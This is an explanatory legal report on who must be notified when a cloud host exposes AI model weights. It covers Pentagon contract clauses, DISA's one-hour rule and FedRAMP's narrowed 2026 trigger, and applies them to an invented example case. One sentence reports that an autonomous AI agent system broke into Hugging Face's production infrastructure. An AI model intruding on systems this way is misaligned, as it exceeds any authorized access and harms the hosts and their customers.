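# Who must be notified when AI model weights held by a cloud host are exposed

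## What does it mean for hosted weights to be exposed, and what makes a notification duty?

AI developers often run their models on another company's cloud, and some large cloud companies keep separate regions for US government work. If an intruder copies a model there, the company that trained it would want to know, and so would the agencies that use it. It is less clear whether anyone has a legal duty to tell them. Lawmakers and agencies wrote most American notification rules for other incidents, such as service interruptions or the exposure of personal data or controlled government information, and the copying of a trained model does not fit neatly into any of these categories.

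### Weights, and why nobody can recall a copy

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, in the text that Counsel Stack hosts, defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how inputs become outputs. RAND, a US research organisation, uses the word for all of a model's learnable parameters and treats them as the core of the model's capabilities. When a user types a question, software converts the text into numbers, runs calculations on them using the weights, and converts the result back into text. Much of that software is free, but the weights are scarce, and they are stored in files like any other data. In a common format that uses two bytes per weight, one terabyte holds about 500 billion weights.

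A developer cannot revoke stolen weights the way an owner can change a stolen password. It can cut off a customer who reaches the model through an official service, but it cannot shut down a copy that a thief runs on other machines. Training a better model does not disable the stolen copy either. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting models in use, points out that a competitor who obtains the weights can reuse, fine-tune or serve the model at negligible marginal cost. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, puts the cost of training a frontier model at hundreds of millions of dollars. It also warns of a danger to the public, since whoever holds the weights could remove the safeguards and pass the model on.

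It is hard to say how often hosted weights are exposed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Less than a year later, intruders reached a few customers' unfinished models in breaches at the AI host Fireworks AI.

### Developer, host and government customer

The arrangement involves three parties. The developer trained the model and owns the weights. The host is the cloud company that stores and runs them. The government customer is the agency or military office that sends prompts to the model and receives its outputs, but never holds the weights.

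Developers used to let few other companies hold their weights. In October 2023 OpenAI wrote that it did not distribute its proprietary weights beyond itself and Microsoft, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. By June 2026 its GPT models were running on Amazon's government cloud, AWS GovCloud. AWS's *OpenAI GPT, OpenAI GPT OSS, and NVIDIA Nemotron models on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) announced their approval at FedRAMP High, the strictest tier of the security programme for civilian agencies' cloud services, and at Impact Levels 4 and 5, the Defense Department's tiers for sensitive unclassified work. Anthropic's Claude models had received the same approvals a year earlier, and Anthropic offered them to both federal agencies and defense organisations (*Claude in Amazon Bedrock*, 2025). AWS (2026) added Claude Fable 5.1 to the government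 regions on September 1, 2026. One host can therefore hold a model that serves both civilian agencies and the Defense Department.

The host's technical position is unlike the other two. It can encrypt stored weights but must decrypt them to run the model, so its machines handle them in usable form. *CloakLM* also notes that a deployed model stays unchanged across millions of requests, often on rented or shared hardware. This gives an intruder plenty of time to attack the same weights.

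A developer that hands its weights to a cloud host sees little of what happens to them afterward. Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service for running other companies' models, keeps a separate deployment account for each developer's models. AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* explains that the developer cannot access that account. Microsoft likewise hosts OpenAI's models inside its own cloud and does not make customers' prompts or outputs available to OpenAI.

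What the host can see depends on the model. The European cloud edition of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes a design that gives AWS operators no access to customer data, but lists exceptions. According to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS keeps prompts and outputs for Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 for up to 30 days and may have staff review them. It keeps nothing for Claude Opus 4.8. Microsoft lets authorized employees read prompts that its abuse monitoring has flagged.

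These retained prompts are separate from the weights. Running a model does not write the conversation into it, and Microsoft describes its hosted models as stateless, with no prompts or outputs stored inside. A thief who copies only the commercial weights therefore gets none of the customer's conversations, but one with broad access to the host's systems might take both, so investigators would have to check for each.

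In fine-tuning, the customer supplies its own documents or examples, and further training adjusts the weights to fit them. AWS creates a private copy of the model for that customer and allows the customer to hold the encryption key, with a grant that lets Bedrock use it. The copy still contains most of what the developer built, but it also carries the effects of the customer's data, so the customer may have its own reasons to want a warning if it is exposed.

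### Who finds out first

The host will usually have the first evidence of a theft, because the theft happens on its machines. A login from an unfamiliar place or a burst of outbound traffic leaves traces in the host's logs, which the developer cannot read. An answer on AWS's support forum, *Is there any documentation on how AWS Bedrock can be HIPAA eligible*, quotes company documentation that says so. The developer may see nothing wrong, since it still has its original copy and the service keeps answering prompts. But if the stolen weights appear on a public website, the developer may spot them before the host notices a break-in.

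Even a host that detects an intrusion quickly may not know for some time whom to notify. In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other developers, found that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its production infrastructure. When the company published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) later that week, it was still working out whether the breach had affected partners or customers.

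A fuller timeline is available for the breaches at Fireworks, which runs models for more than 10,000 customers. Greig (2026) reported in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that Fireworks discovered a first break-in on October 6, 2026. On October 24, intruders reached its development machines through a compromised outside cloud provider. Fireworks detected this second intrusion the same day, according to 杨 (2026) in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, on the Chinese news site DoNews. Notion, which makes workplace software, was a Fireworks customer. Its *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) records that Fireworks first contacted it on the evening of November 2, nine days after the second intrusion, about what turned out to be synthetic test data. On November 6, Fireworks warned that the intruders might have reached customer data as well. It confirmed the final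 list of files on November 8, and Notion wrote to its affected customers the next day.

Notion depended on Fireworks as a customer, and the files it worried about were chat transcripts. A developer whose weights were stored on a host's machines would have depended on the host in much the same way. Fireworks itself relied on a cloud provider, so news from that provider had to go through Fireworks to reach Notion.

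### Four ways to expose weights

Exposure here means any unauthorized access to, copying of, or disclosure of weights, whether or not anyone then misuses them. These events differ in what an investigator can prove and in how much damage they do.

Unauthorized access means that someone without permission reached the files, or a system from which they could read them, whether or not they took anything. Reports of the Fireworks breaches do not clearly distinguish access from theft. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) quotes the company's statement that the first breach "impacted" some accounts' "secrets, datasets and incomplete models", which does not establish whether the intruders kept copies. 杨 describes the unfinished weights as leaked in one line and as illegally accessed in another.

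A thief who copies the weights has a working duplicate. Copying can be quick, since a terabyte takes about 13 minutes to transfer at ten gigabits per second. Logs of outbound traffic are the most obvious evidence of copying, if the host keeps them and the intruder has not altered them. A public leak exposes the weights further, because anyone can then download them and the developer loses control of every later copy.

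A storage drive can also go missing from a data centre, and its contents may never be read. If the host encrypted the drive and kept the key elsewhere, whoever finds it cannot read the data. A large model may also be spread across many drives, so that one drive holds only a fragment. A drive can be lost without anyone breaking into a computer system, so rules written about cyberattacks may not cover the loss.

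Two other kinds of abuse resemble weight theft and can do a developer serious harm, but neither gives anyone the weights. In "LLMjacking", the tactic that Fireworks linked to its own breaches, criminals steal the credentials for a hosted model and use the model or resell access to it at the victim's expense. Greig reported that Google's investigators saw fraudulent charges above $100,000 in a single day. Distillation means sending a model large numbers of queries and training another model on the answers. In September 2026 the US agencies NSA, FBI and CISA warned that six China-based firms had done this to leading American models (eSecurity Planet, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, 2026).

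### The six parts of a notification duty

A notification duty specifies who must give notice, what triggers the duty, who must be notified, the deadline, what the notice must contain and the penalty for failing to give it. Statutes, regulations and contracts can all create such duties, though the penalty for breaching a contractual duty may be damages or loss of the contract.

A party can owe notice even when the intruder entered someone else's systems. Hackers took data on Uber drivers, among other material, through Fireworks, and Uber filed breach notices with several state attorneys general. The filings showed at least 7,870 affected people in three states, according to Bureau of AI's *Hackers stole data on thousands of Uber drivers* (2026). A notice to one recipient also may not reach the others, so a host could satisfy a regulator without the developer hearing anything.

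In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) reviewed the federal reporting rules then in force, whose deadlines ranged from one hour to 60 days, according to a law firm's summary, *DHS Calls for Critical Harmonization of Cyber Incident Reporting*. A deadline also depends on when the clock starts. The review recommended starting it when a company "reasonably believes" that a reportable incident has occurred, as Skadden's *Federal Report Proposes Harmonization of Divergent Cyber Incident Reporting Regimes* (2023) explains. In Notion's case, a 72-hour clock that started with the first call on November 2 would have run out on the evening of November 5, before Fireworks had warned that customer data might be involved.

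A notification form may also require the host to list the systems affected, the information lost and the method of attack, when the host may know only one of these in the first hours of an investigation. Some rules therefore allow a short first report and later updates.

### Three kinds of trigger

For weights, the trigger usually determines whether notice is required before the other five parts need to be considered. Triggers fall into three broad kinds, though a single rule can combine them.

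A data trigger depends on what the intruder obtained. State breach laws like those behind Uber's notices require a company to give notice when the stolen files contain particular information about people. A system trigger applies when someone compromises a computer system of a listed type, even if the files on it were of no special kind. Parts of the defense contracting rules use a system trigger.

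A harm trigger depends on the consequences of the exposure. The DHS review found federal rules with triggers such as "substantial loss" or "serious impact", which agencies interpreted differently. California's frontier AI law includes a harm trigger and explicitly mentions weights. In the text reproduced by ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), one kind of "critical safety incident" is unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury.

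Suppose an intruder copies one set of commercial weights from a government cloud server that holds nothing else. A rule about stolen personal records would not apply, assuming the weights do not count as such records. A rule about break-ins to government cloud servers would apply at once, whatever the server held. A rule about injuries would require a report only if somebody used the copy to hurt someone, perhaps a year later and in another country. By then it may be impossible to trace the injury to the theft.

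### The example case

The example case is invented. At 09:00 on a Monday, a host discovers that someone has used a stolen administrator credential to copy a one-terabyte set of model weights from its government cloud region to an outside server. The weights belong to a separate company, the developer. A Defense Department office and a civilian agency both use the model in that region. The host finds no sign in its logs that the intruder read any prompts, outputs or agency files.

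The case has two versions. In version A, the copied weights are the developer's unmodified commercial weights, with no further training on a customer's data. In version B, the copied weights had been fine-tuned on controlled defense documents, which are unclassified but which law or policy requires their holders to protect.

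## Must a defense contractor report exposed weights to the Pentagon?

The Defense Department (DoD) writes contractors' reporting duties into their contracts. The standard terms come from the DFARS, DoD's supplement to the purchasing rules that all federal agencies follow, and two of its clauses cover break-ins. The safeguarding clause, 252.204-7012 (*Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting*, 2024), deals with contractors' systems that hold controlled defense information. The cloud clause, 252.239-7010 (*Cloud Computing Services*, 2023), applies when a contractor uses cloud computing to provide IT services to DoD.

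Neither clause mentions AI models, but either can require a report when an intruder copies weights, because the duty depends mainly on which system the intruder broke into. The clauses bind only companies whose contracts contain them. A host that sells computing to a DoD office will usually have to report, while a developer that only licenses its model to that host may not have to.

### What counts as a cyber incident

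Both clauses define a "cyber incident" identically, as actions taken through computer networks that result in a compromise, or in an actual or potentially adverse effect on an information system or the information in it. A "compromise" includes any disclosure of information to unauthorized persons, as well as a violation of a system's security policy in which someone may have disclosed, altered, destroyed or lost something, or copied information to unauthorized media.

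A compromise can involve information that does not belong to the government. Weights are information stored on a system, so an intruder who sends them over a network to an outside server has caused a compromise. The contractor does not have to prove the copying, only that it "may have occurred", which matters when the logs show that an intruder reached the files but not whether the intruder copied them.

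Contractors objected to this breadth while DoD was drafting the rules. According to DoD's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2016), several wanted to strike the words "or potentially" from the definition, and one asked for a list of factors for deciding whether an effect was potentially adverse. DoD kept the words and supplied no list. A host that finds an intruder in its systems therefore has little room to argue that it need not report the intrusion unless it can prove a theft.

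### When a 72-hour report is due

The safeguarding clause adds a condition about the system, which depends on the definition of "covered defense information". This information must be unclassified, and it must be either "controlled technical information" or another type in the government's public registry of controlled unclassified information (CUI) that law, regulation or government-wide policy requires holders to protect. In addition, either DoD must have identified it in the contract and provided it to the contractor, or the contractor must have collected, developed, received, transmitted, used or stored it in support of the contract work. An unclassified system that processes, stores or transmits this information is a "covered contractor information system" if a contractor owns it, or if anyone operates it for a contractor.

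Paragraph (c)(1) of DFARS 252.204-7012 requires a report when the contractor discovers a cyber incident that affects a covered system *or* the covered information on it. In most cases of weight theft, the "or" determines whether a report is required. Suppose a server runs a model for a DoD office whose prompts contain controlled maintenance manuals, and an intruder copies the weights but not the prompts. The contractor must report the theft because it affected a system that processes covered defense information, even though nobody took any of that information. If the same server handled only public documents, the clause would not require a report.

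DoD's earlier rules required contractors to report only incidents that affected controlled technical information. The *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2015) extended both protection and reporting requirements to entire contractor systems. DoD said it urgently needed to know the full scope of attacks on its contractors.

Whether the host must report can depend on where one system ends and another begins. The clause defines an information system only as a "discrete set of information resources" organized to handle information. A host might keep weights in a storage account and load them onto separate machines that handle the prompts. If the intruder reached only the storage account, the host could argue that the account was a separate system with no covered information on it. That argument is weaker if one administrator credential gives access to both, and it fails if the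 intruder copied the weights from the machines that handle the prompts. The clause also requires the host to look beyond the storage account and examine other systems on its network that the intruder may have accessed.

The contractor must report the incident within 72 hours of discovering it. During that time it must also review the affected computers, servers, data and user accounts for evidence that someone compromised covered information, but it cannot delay the report until the review is finished. Companies told DoD in 2016 that three days was too short to investigate an incident and gather everything the form required. DoD replied that they should send whatever they had by the deadline and add the rest later.

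A contractor may also have to report an incident on a system that holds no covered information if the incident affects the contractor's ability to provide "operationally critical support". This is supplies or services that the government has designated as critical for transport or logistics and that are essential to mobilizing, deploying or sustaining the armed forces in a contingency. The contract must identify the work. Copying weights leaves the original in place and the model running, so a theft alone would not normally stop a contractor from planning shipments, for example, but shutting the model down during the investigation might.

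### Are commercial weights themselves covered defense information?

There is a plausible argument that unmodified weights are covered defense information in their own right. "Technical information" under DFARS 252.204-7012 includes technical data and computer software, with data sets, executable code and source code among the examples. Weights are stored data that a program needs in order to work, so they might count as either technical data or computer software. If they were covered, every unclassified contractor system that stored them for DoD work would be a covered system, and the arguments about prompts and storage accounts would not matter.

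However, only *controlled* technical information counts. It must have a military or space application and be subject to controls on, for example, its access, use or release. It must also meet the criteria for one of DoD's distribution statements B to F, the labels that restrict who may receive a technical document. A developer's ordinary commercial secrecy is probably not the kind of control these labels reflect, even though a general-purpose model may well be useful to the military. The definition excludes information that is lawfully public without restrictions, such as openly published weights.

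The link to the contract is easier to establish, because a host stores and uses the weights to perform its work for DoD, and the definition has no exception for a third party's property. In 2016, a commenter asked DoD to exclude a contractor's own information that the contractor did not deliver to the government, but DoD did not add that exclusion to the definition. However, DoD described the contractor's task as recognizing covered information that it "is developing during contract performance", and a developer will normally have finished its commercial weights before the contract began.

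Export controls could change the answer. The CUI registry includes export-controlled information, and DoD said in 2016 that such information is covered defense information when a contractor uses it for a DoD contract, but not when it is unrelated to DoD work. If export controls applied to a model's weights, the copy in a host's government region might be covered while an identical copy in its commercial region was not.

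Unmodified commercial weights are probably not covered defense information unless export controls apply to them or DoD has brought them under the contract's protections. Weights fine-tuned on controlled documents are much more likely to qualify.

### The cloud clause covers every incident

Paragraph (d) of DFARS 252.239-7010 requires the contractor to report "all cyber incidents" related to the cloud service it supplies to DoD. The requirement doesn't depend on the type of data, so if an intruder copies weights from a service that a DoD office uses, the host must report it even if the office has sent the model only public documents.

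Cloud companies asked for narrower reporting duties. One proposed in 2016 that hosts report only an actual or reasonably suspected disclosure of customer data. A host would then not have had to report an exposure of model weights alone, since the developer's weights are not the DoD customer's data. Another company wanted hosts to notify the customer and let the customer decide whether to tell the government, because hosts often do not know what their customers have stored.

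DoD rejected both ideas, reasoning that an incident on shared infrastructure could affect DoD data and the host's security accreditation, so the host should report every such incident. DoD also said that a host that could not see what kind of data it was storing should treat any breach as a cyber incident. It acknowledged that some hosts might have to change their commercial terms of service before they could report this way.

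The incident must still relate to the service under the contract. If an intruder copies the same model from the host's commercial region, the DoD service may be unaffected. The host would have more reason to report if the intruder's stolen credential also gave access to the government region, or if both regions ran on the same control software.

A host might cite another definition in the cloud clause as a reason not to report. "Government-related data" means material that a contractor creates or obtains by storing, processing or communicating government data. It excludes business records and "software coding or algorithms that are not uniquely applied to the Government data". Unmodified weights fall outside the definition for two reasons. The developer did not produce them by handling government data, and the same model serves commercial customers.

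The rules for government-related data show why the exclusion exists. A contractor may use this data only to manage the environment that supports the government's data, unless DoD permits other uses. The contractor must also give it to the contracting officer, the official who manages the contract for DoD, and dispose of it as the contract directs. Without the exclusion, these rules would cover general-purpose software, and a host might have to give DoD a copy of the developer's model and then delete its own copy. The exclusion does not affect paragraph (d), which applies to incidents and does not use the term "government-related data."

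### The one-hour deadline

Paragraph (d) also contains no deadline, but paragraph (b)(2) requires safeguards in line with DoD's Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide. The edition for hosts, the Defense Information Systems Agency's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (January 2025), requires an initial report within one hour after the host's security team has first checked the incident and decided that it is reportable. This deadline applies at all of DoD's impact levels.

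The one-hour deadline therefore starts running later than the 72-hour one. A host that notices strange traffic at 09:00 and decides at 14:00 that the incident is reportable has until 15:00 to send its first report. The reporting rules set no time limit for this initial check. But a host must report once an incident is "very likely" rather than wait for certainty, and the first report may be incomplete.

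The cloud clause refers to the edition of the guide in effect when DoD issued the solicitation, unless the contracting officer authorizes another. The 2025 deadline therefore may not apply to a host with an older contract, which needs to check the edition that applies.

DISA also requires each host to have an approved incident response plan before it can receive DoD authorization. The plan must treat unauthorized access to "systems or facilities storing or processing government data" as a breach, which would include copying only weights from such a system. The plan must also provide for notice "of any breach of government data". A host could read those words as requiring notice only when data is stolen, but it would still have to comply with the cloud clause, which covers all incidents.

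### Stolen disks and classified systems

The definitions in both DFARS clauses cover only actions taken "through the use of computer networks". Read literally, neither clause requires a report when a technician carries a storage drive out of a data centre, even if the drive holds a complete, readable copy of the weights. If the technician used a network account to find the right drive or switch off an alarm, the incident would probably count under both definitions.

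DISA's guide closes part of this gap for authorized hosts. Its definition of a breach includes unauthorized access to facilities and access in "nonelectronic form", so a host's plan must cover the removal of a drive. The guide does not cover a defense contractor that keeps a model on its own machines and has only the safeguarding clause in its contract.

The safeguarding clause covers only unclassified systems. In 2015, DoD left its industrial security manual to govern incidents involving classified information on contractors' classified systems. Cloud hosts that handle information up to the secret level report through secure channels.

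### Ninety days of evidence

Both clauses require the contractor to preserve images (full copies) of all known affected systems, and the relevant monitoring data and captured network traffic, for at least 90 days after it submits the report. This gives DoD time to request or decline the material. DoD may also ask for access to any further information or equipment it needs for forensic analysis, and the contractor must hand over any malicious software it isolates. DISA lists logs, memory captures, drive images and system snapshots among the items a host may need to keep. For a large model spread across many servers, that could be a lot of data.

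An image of a server that was running a model may contain the weights, so the host could give DoD a copy of the model without the developer's involvement. The safeguarding clause requires the government to protect trade secrets and other proprietary information it obtains this way. The host, as the contractor, should mark such material as far as practicable, even though the weights belong to the developer.

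Commenters raised a similar worry in 2016 about the outside firms that help DoD with forensic work. One wanted DoD to notify the company the data originally came from whenever a third party gained access to it. DoD answered that these firms work under restrictions on how they use and disclose the data, and it did not add a duty to notify anyone.

### Subcontractors and outside clouds

Both are flow-down clauses, which a contractor must repeat in some of its subcontracts. The contractor must include the safeguarding clause in subcontracts for operationally critical support and in those whose performance will involve covered defense information, changing it only to identify the parties. In 2016, DoD took the position that a subcontractor that refuses the terms must not have covered defense information on its systems. The cloud clause must go into all subcontracts that involve or may involve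 cloud services. Both requirements also apply to subcontracts for commercial services.

How much a developer learns through these terms depends on its place in the contracting chain. Suppose the developer sells its model to DoD as the main contractor and rents machines from a host. If the safeguarding clause applies to the host as a subcontractor, the host must report an incident directly to DoD and then, as soon as practicable, give the developer the report number that DoD assigns. DoD left the two companies to decide whether the host shares anything more. From the number alone, the developer would know that something had happened. The cloud clause contains no similar requirement.

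When the host is the main contractor and licenses the model from the developer, the flow-down terms may require the developer to report incidents on its own systems, if it counts as a subcontractor at all. They do not require the host to tell its suppliers about incidents on the host's systems, so a developer whose weights are held entirely by the host may receive no notice.

The safeguarding clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, has a separate rule for a contractor's own use of an outside cloud. If an aircraft manufacturer lets its engineers search controlled drawings with a hosted model, for example, the cloud provider is serving the manufacturer rather than running an IT service for DoD, so paragraph (b)(2)(ii)(D) applies. The manufacturer must make sure that the provider meets security requirements equivalent to FedRAMP Moderate, the middle tier of the civilian cloud security programme, and complies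 with paragraphs (c) to (g), which cover incident reports, malicious software, preservation, forensic access and damage assessment.

DoD said in 2016 that the ordinary flow-down requirement does not apply to a provider in this position. The manufacturer must obtain compliance through its own agreement with the provider, which may have no contract with DoD. When one commenter assumed that the provider could tell the manufacturer about an incident and let the manufacturer report it, DoD did not confirm this and repeated that the provider must meet the clause's reporting requirements. If an intruder copied the weights from the machines that processed the drawings, the incident would be reportable for the same reason as one on a contractor's own server.

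### Who receives the report

Contractors file reports for unclassified systems through DIBNet, a DoD website that requires a DoD-approved digital certificate. The certificate is worth obtaining before an incident, though DISA gives hosts a telephone number and an email address to use if they cannot get in. The DoD Cyber Crime Center receives the reports. Under DFARS PGI's *Cloud Computing*, a set of procedures for DoD's contracting staff, the center emails each cloud incident report to the contracting officers the contractor named in it, who notify the DoD offices with affected contracts.

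DISA's guide requires the host to identify the affected DoD missions when it distributes the report. If the host shares an unclassified service with agencies outside DoD, the guide also requires it to report to the cyber defense team that protects the DoD customer's systems and to US-CERT, the Homeland Security team whose work CISA has since absorbed. This rule covers a government region that serves both military and civilian customers.

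None of these procedures includes the developer. The safeguarding clause allows DoD to share information from reports with outside parties, including law enforcement agencies and anyone who may be called upon to help diagnose or mitigate an incident. A developer could qualify, since it knows its own model and could help search for stolen copies, but DoD has no obligation to contact it. The cloud clause has no corresponding passage on sharing.

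DISA's requirements for a host's response plan come closest to creating a duty to notify developers. The government may require the plan to include procedures for how "individuals or entities affected by an incident" will learn of it, and from whom. A host could name developers there, but the guide does not mention them, so whether a developer is notified would depend on what the government required and what DISA approved.

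### The 2026 overhaul

In December 2025, DoD began reorganizing the DFARS as part of a wider rewrite of federal purchasing rules. The law firm Miles & Stockbridge's summary, *DoD Reorganizes Cybersecurity Clauses in Follow up to FAR ‘Overhaul’*, concludes that the cybersecurity changes were mostly structural. DoD moved the instructions for using the safeguarding clause from part 204 of the DFARS to part 240, but the clause kept its number and its reporting duties.

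DoD's *Class Deviation* (2026), a July revision, still directs contracting officers to include the safeguarding clause in DoD contracts, except those solely for commercially available off-the-shelf items. The directive expressly covers contracts for commercial services, so a host that sells access to a standard model cannot safely assume that the exception applies. The revision also suspended the next phase of DoD's cybersecurity certification scheme but left the clause's security requirements in force.

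The status of the cloud clause is less clear. Part 239 had contained the instructions for using the clause, and a separate DoD order, the *Class Deviation* for that part, took effect on February 1, 2026. The codified DFARS of May 7, 2026 still contained the clause's January 2023 text. These deviations are temporary and remain outside the codified rules until DoD completes a formal rulemaking, which Miles & Stockbridge expects to take a few years. In the meantime, contracts may mix old and new terms, so a host has to check the wording of its own contracts.

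### How many reports, and what happens to a contractor that stays silent

DoD's *Information Collection Requirements* (2026) estimates 16,223 responses a year from 1,971 respondents. The estimate combines reports under the two clauses with bidders' requests to depart from particular security controls and their statements of whether they expect to use cloud computing, so it is not a count of break-ins.

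The average response takes 0.42 hours, or about 25 minutes, which is plausible for a short statement but very quick for an account of a network intrusion. DoD's earlier *Supporting Statement* (2022) estimated 16,108 respondents for the cloud-use statement alone. Most of the current responses are probably statements of that kind too. The published total does not count incident reports separately, so it does not show how many involve AI models.

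Neither clause sets a fine for failing to report. A contractor that fails to report when required breaches its contract, and DoD can use its ordinary remedies, including termination. The False Claims Act creates a larger risk. It lets the government recover three times its losses, plus penalties, from a company that knowingly makes false claims for payment. A host that kept billing DoD while concealing a reportable theft could be sued under the Act. The government would have to show that the host acted knowingly and that the concealment was material to payment. That would be hard if the host had honestly misjudged whether the loss of weights was reportable.

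DoD has tried to make reporting less risky for contractors. Under the July 2026 revision, a contracting officer cannot treat a report alone as evidence that the contractor's security was inadequate. The officer must consult DoD's cybersecurity staff and consider the incident as part of an overall assessment.

### Version A: unmodified weights

Applying these rules to version A of the example case requires assuming that the host sells the service directly to the DoD office, the contract contains both clauses and the 2025 guide, and the office sends controlled documents to the model.

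The intruder used a network to copy information to an unauthorized server, so this is a cyber incident. Because it relates to the service the DoD office buys, the cloud clause requires a report. The host discovers the copying at 09:00 on Monday. If its security team decides at 11:00 that the incident is reportable, the first report is due by noon.

The safeguarding clause also applies if the intruder took the weights from the system that processes the office's controlled documents. It gives the host 72 hours to report, until 09:00 on Thursday. Both reports go through DIBNet, so one filing on Monday could probably meet both deadlines, and the host could add details later. The host should report that it found no sign in its logs of anyone reading prompts or agency files, but this finding does not remove either duty to report. If the office had sent the model only public documents, and the system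 held no other covered information, the host would have just the Monday deadline to meet.

The DoD office should learn of the exposure from its contracting officer. Because a civilian agency uses the same region, the host must also report to the US-CERT function at CISA. The host must keep images of the affected machines for at least 90 days after filing. Neither clause requires it to notify the developer, even though the developer's weights are the only thing known to be missing.

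## Must a cloud provider authorized under FedRAMP report exposed weights?

The civilian agency in the example case has no defense contract through which it might learn of a theft. It depends on the rules of FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, which reviews commercial cloud services so that each agency does not have to start its own review from scratch. Hosts with a FedRAMP certification must follow its incident rules, which changed in June 2026. The older rules probably require a host to report a theft of weights alone within an hour. The new rules usually do not, unless the theft also affects an agency's data or is likely to. Most hosts with existing certifications have until mid-2027 to switch, so for now whether a host must report depends on which rules it follows.

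### Certification classes

In 2026 FedRAMP stopped "authorizing" services at Low, Moderate or High impact and began "certifying" them in Classes A to D. Class B corresponds to Low, Class C to Moderate and Class D to High, according to *FedRAMP Solicits Public Comment on Overhaul to Incident Communications Procedures* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring. Class A is a new status for pilots. FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* explains that each agency has to decide for itself whether to accept a service's risks, but many people had taken an authorization to mean that the whole government accepted them.

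A host's class describes how much information about its security it promises to give agencies, and how fast. FedRAMP warns that the class does not rank how secure a service is, and that some hosts with excellent security choose a low class to keep their government prices in line with commercial ones. After a theft of weights, the class matters mainly because it sets the reporting deadline.

Certifications also come in two types: the older Rev5, based mainly on documented plans, and 20x, based mainly on measured results. The OpenAI and Claude models on Amazon's government cloud had approval at FedRAMP High, which corresponds to Class D. The 20x version of Class D is still a pilot, and FedRAMP planned to take applications for it in the first week of December 2026. A host that offers a model at that level today therefore almost certainly has a Rev5 certification.

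### The older rule

FedRAMP's *Incident Communication*, which sets out the older procedures, requires a host to report a confirmed or suspected event that has harmed or might have harmed the confidentiality, integrity or availability of "assets or services provided by the service offering". The theft of model weights fits this description well. The agency pays to use the model, so it is natural to call the model an asset of the service, and copying it destroys its confidentiality.

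The same procedures also describe the duty as covering a loss of confidentiality of the cloud service itself. This weakens an argument a host could make, that the weights are not "provided" because the agency receives only the model's answers. An earlier edition, FedRAMP (2021), extended the duty to any data that the service "stores, processes, or transmits", which includes stored weights. A potential loss is enough to trigger the duty, even without proof that anyone copied the weights.

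The report is due within one hour after the host's top-level security team or IT department identifies the incident. It goes to FedRAMP, to the security contacts at the agencies and to any customer that the host knows or suspects the incident has affected. The host must also tell CISA if it knows or suspects that the attack came by one of the routes on CISA's list, or if it hasn't yet identified the route. The host then sends daily updates until recovery is complete, followed by a final report on the cause and the lessons learned.

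A developer that rents the host's machines to run its own certified service could be among the recipients, because FedRAMP counts other certified cloud companies among a host's customers. A developer that licenses its model to the host is a supplier, and the procedures do not require anyone to notify suppliers.

The position was less clear for hosts in the 20x pilot. The pilot version of FedRAMP's *Incident Communications Procedures* kept the one-hour deadline but used FedRAMP's own definition of an incident, which then covered only events affecting agency data. Read strictly, the pilot version did not apply to a theft of weights alone. FedRAMP may not have intended that result, since it described the pilot version as a conversion of the general procedures whose only notable change concerned file formats.

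### The two-step test

The new rules are part of the Consolidated Rules for 2026, which FedRAMP launched on June 24, 2026. FedRAMP's *Incident Evaluation and Communication* requires the host first to recognize an incident and then to decide whether it is reportable.

Federal information security law defines an incident as an event that unlawfully endangers, or is about to endanger, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or of the system that holds it. Breaking a law, a security policy or an acceptable use policy also counts. The definition applies regardless of who owns the information. An intruder who copies weights with a stolen password has caused an incident on both grounds.

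At the second step, the host asks whether the incident affects, or is likely to affect, the confidentiality or integrity of "federal customer data". If not, the host handles the incident under its own policies and does not have to report it under these rules. The cloud clause in defense contracts does not include this second step.

FedRAMP's incident reporting trigger used to cover both systems and data, but now covers only data. Service interruptions also no longer require an incident report, and hosts share information about them under separate availability rules.

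### Why FedRAMP narrowed the rule

FedRAMP published a draft of the change, *RFC-0031 Updated Incident Communications Procedures*, in April 2026. It admitted that hosts had not consistently followed the older procedures, that nobody had consistently enforced them, and that most certified hosts "rarely notify FedRAMP of an incident". It blamed the broad, vague wording of those procedures. It wanted hosts to focus on meaningful incidents that an agency would not otherwise know about.

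Lawyers who advise hosts welcomed the greater clarity. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Proposes Major Overhaul of Incident Reporting Requirements, Solicits Feedback* (2026) observed that hosts had found "potential" loss difficult to apply. Crowell & Moring called the proposed trigger "significantly narrower" than the old one. Some commenters thought the broad new definition of an incident meant more reporting, but FedRAMP replied that it had reduced the scope overall.

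Neither the draft nor FedRAMP's later account of the comments discusses model weights, so their removal from the rule looks like a side effect of a decision about agency data. It is also unclear how much agencies have lost in practice, since most hosts ignored the broader duty and it may have produced few reports of stolen weights or anything else. But an agency that wanted its host to comply with that duty could cite the older text.

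When FedRAMP narrowed the duty to report, it also increased supervision. It must now periodically review how hosts apply the rules, including hosts that send no reports. A host that does not know the rules or has not set up proper procedures must agree to a corrective action plan. If it does not comply within three months, FedRAMP may revoke its certification. The 2021 procedures also began with a corrective action plan and allowed suspension after a second failure to report.

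### Which rule applies when

FedRAMP's older procedures appear to still bind some hosts, although FedRAMP has moved them to a legacy site and describes them as reference material for the transition. According to FedRAMP's *Rev5 Deadlines*, hosts with existing Rev5 certifications could adopt the new incident rules from July 4, 2026, but did not have to. The dates for 20x, which FedRAMP lists separately, are earlier for new applicants.

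| Host's certification | December 2026 | January to May 2027 | After June 1, 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing Rev5 | Older rule, unless the host has already adopted the new one | New rule due; a host that has not adopted it needs a plan to do so by June 1 | New rule |
| New Rev5, applied for after January 1, 2027 | Not applicable | New rule | New rule |
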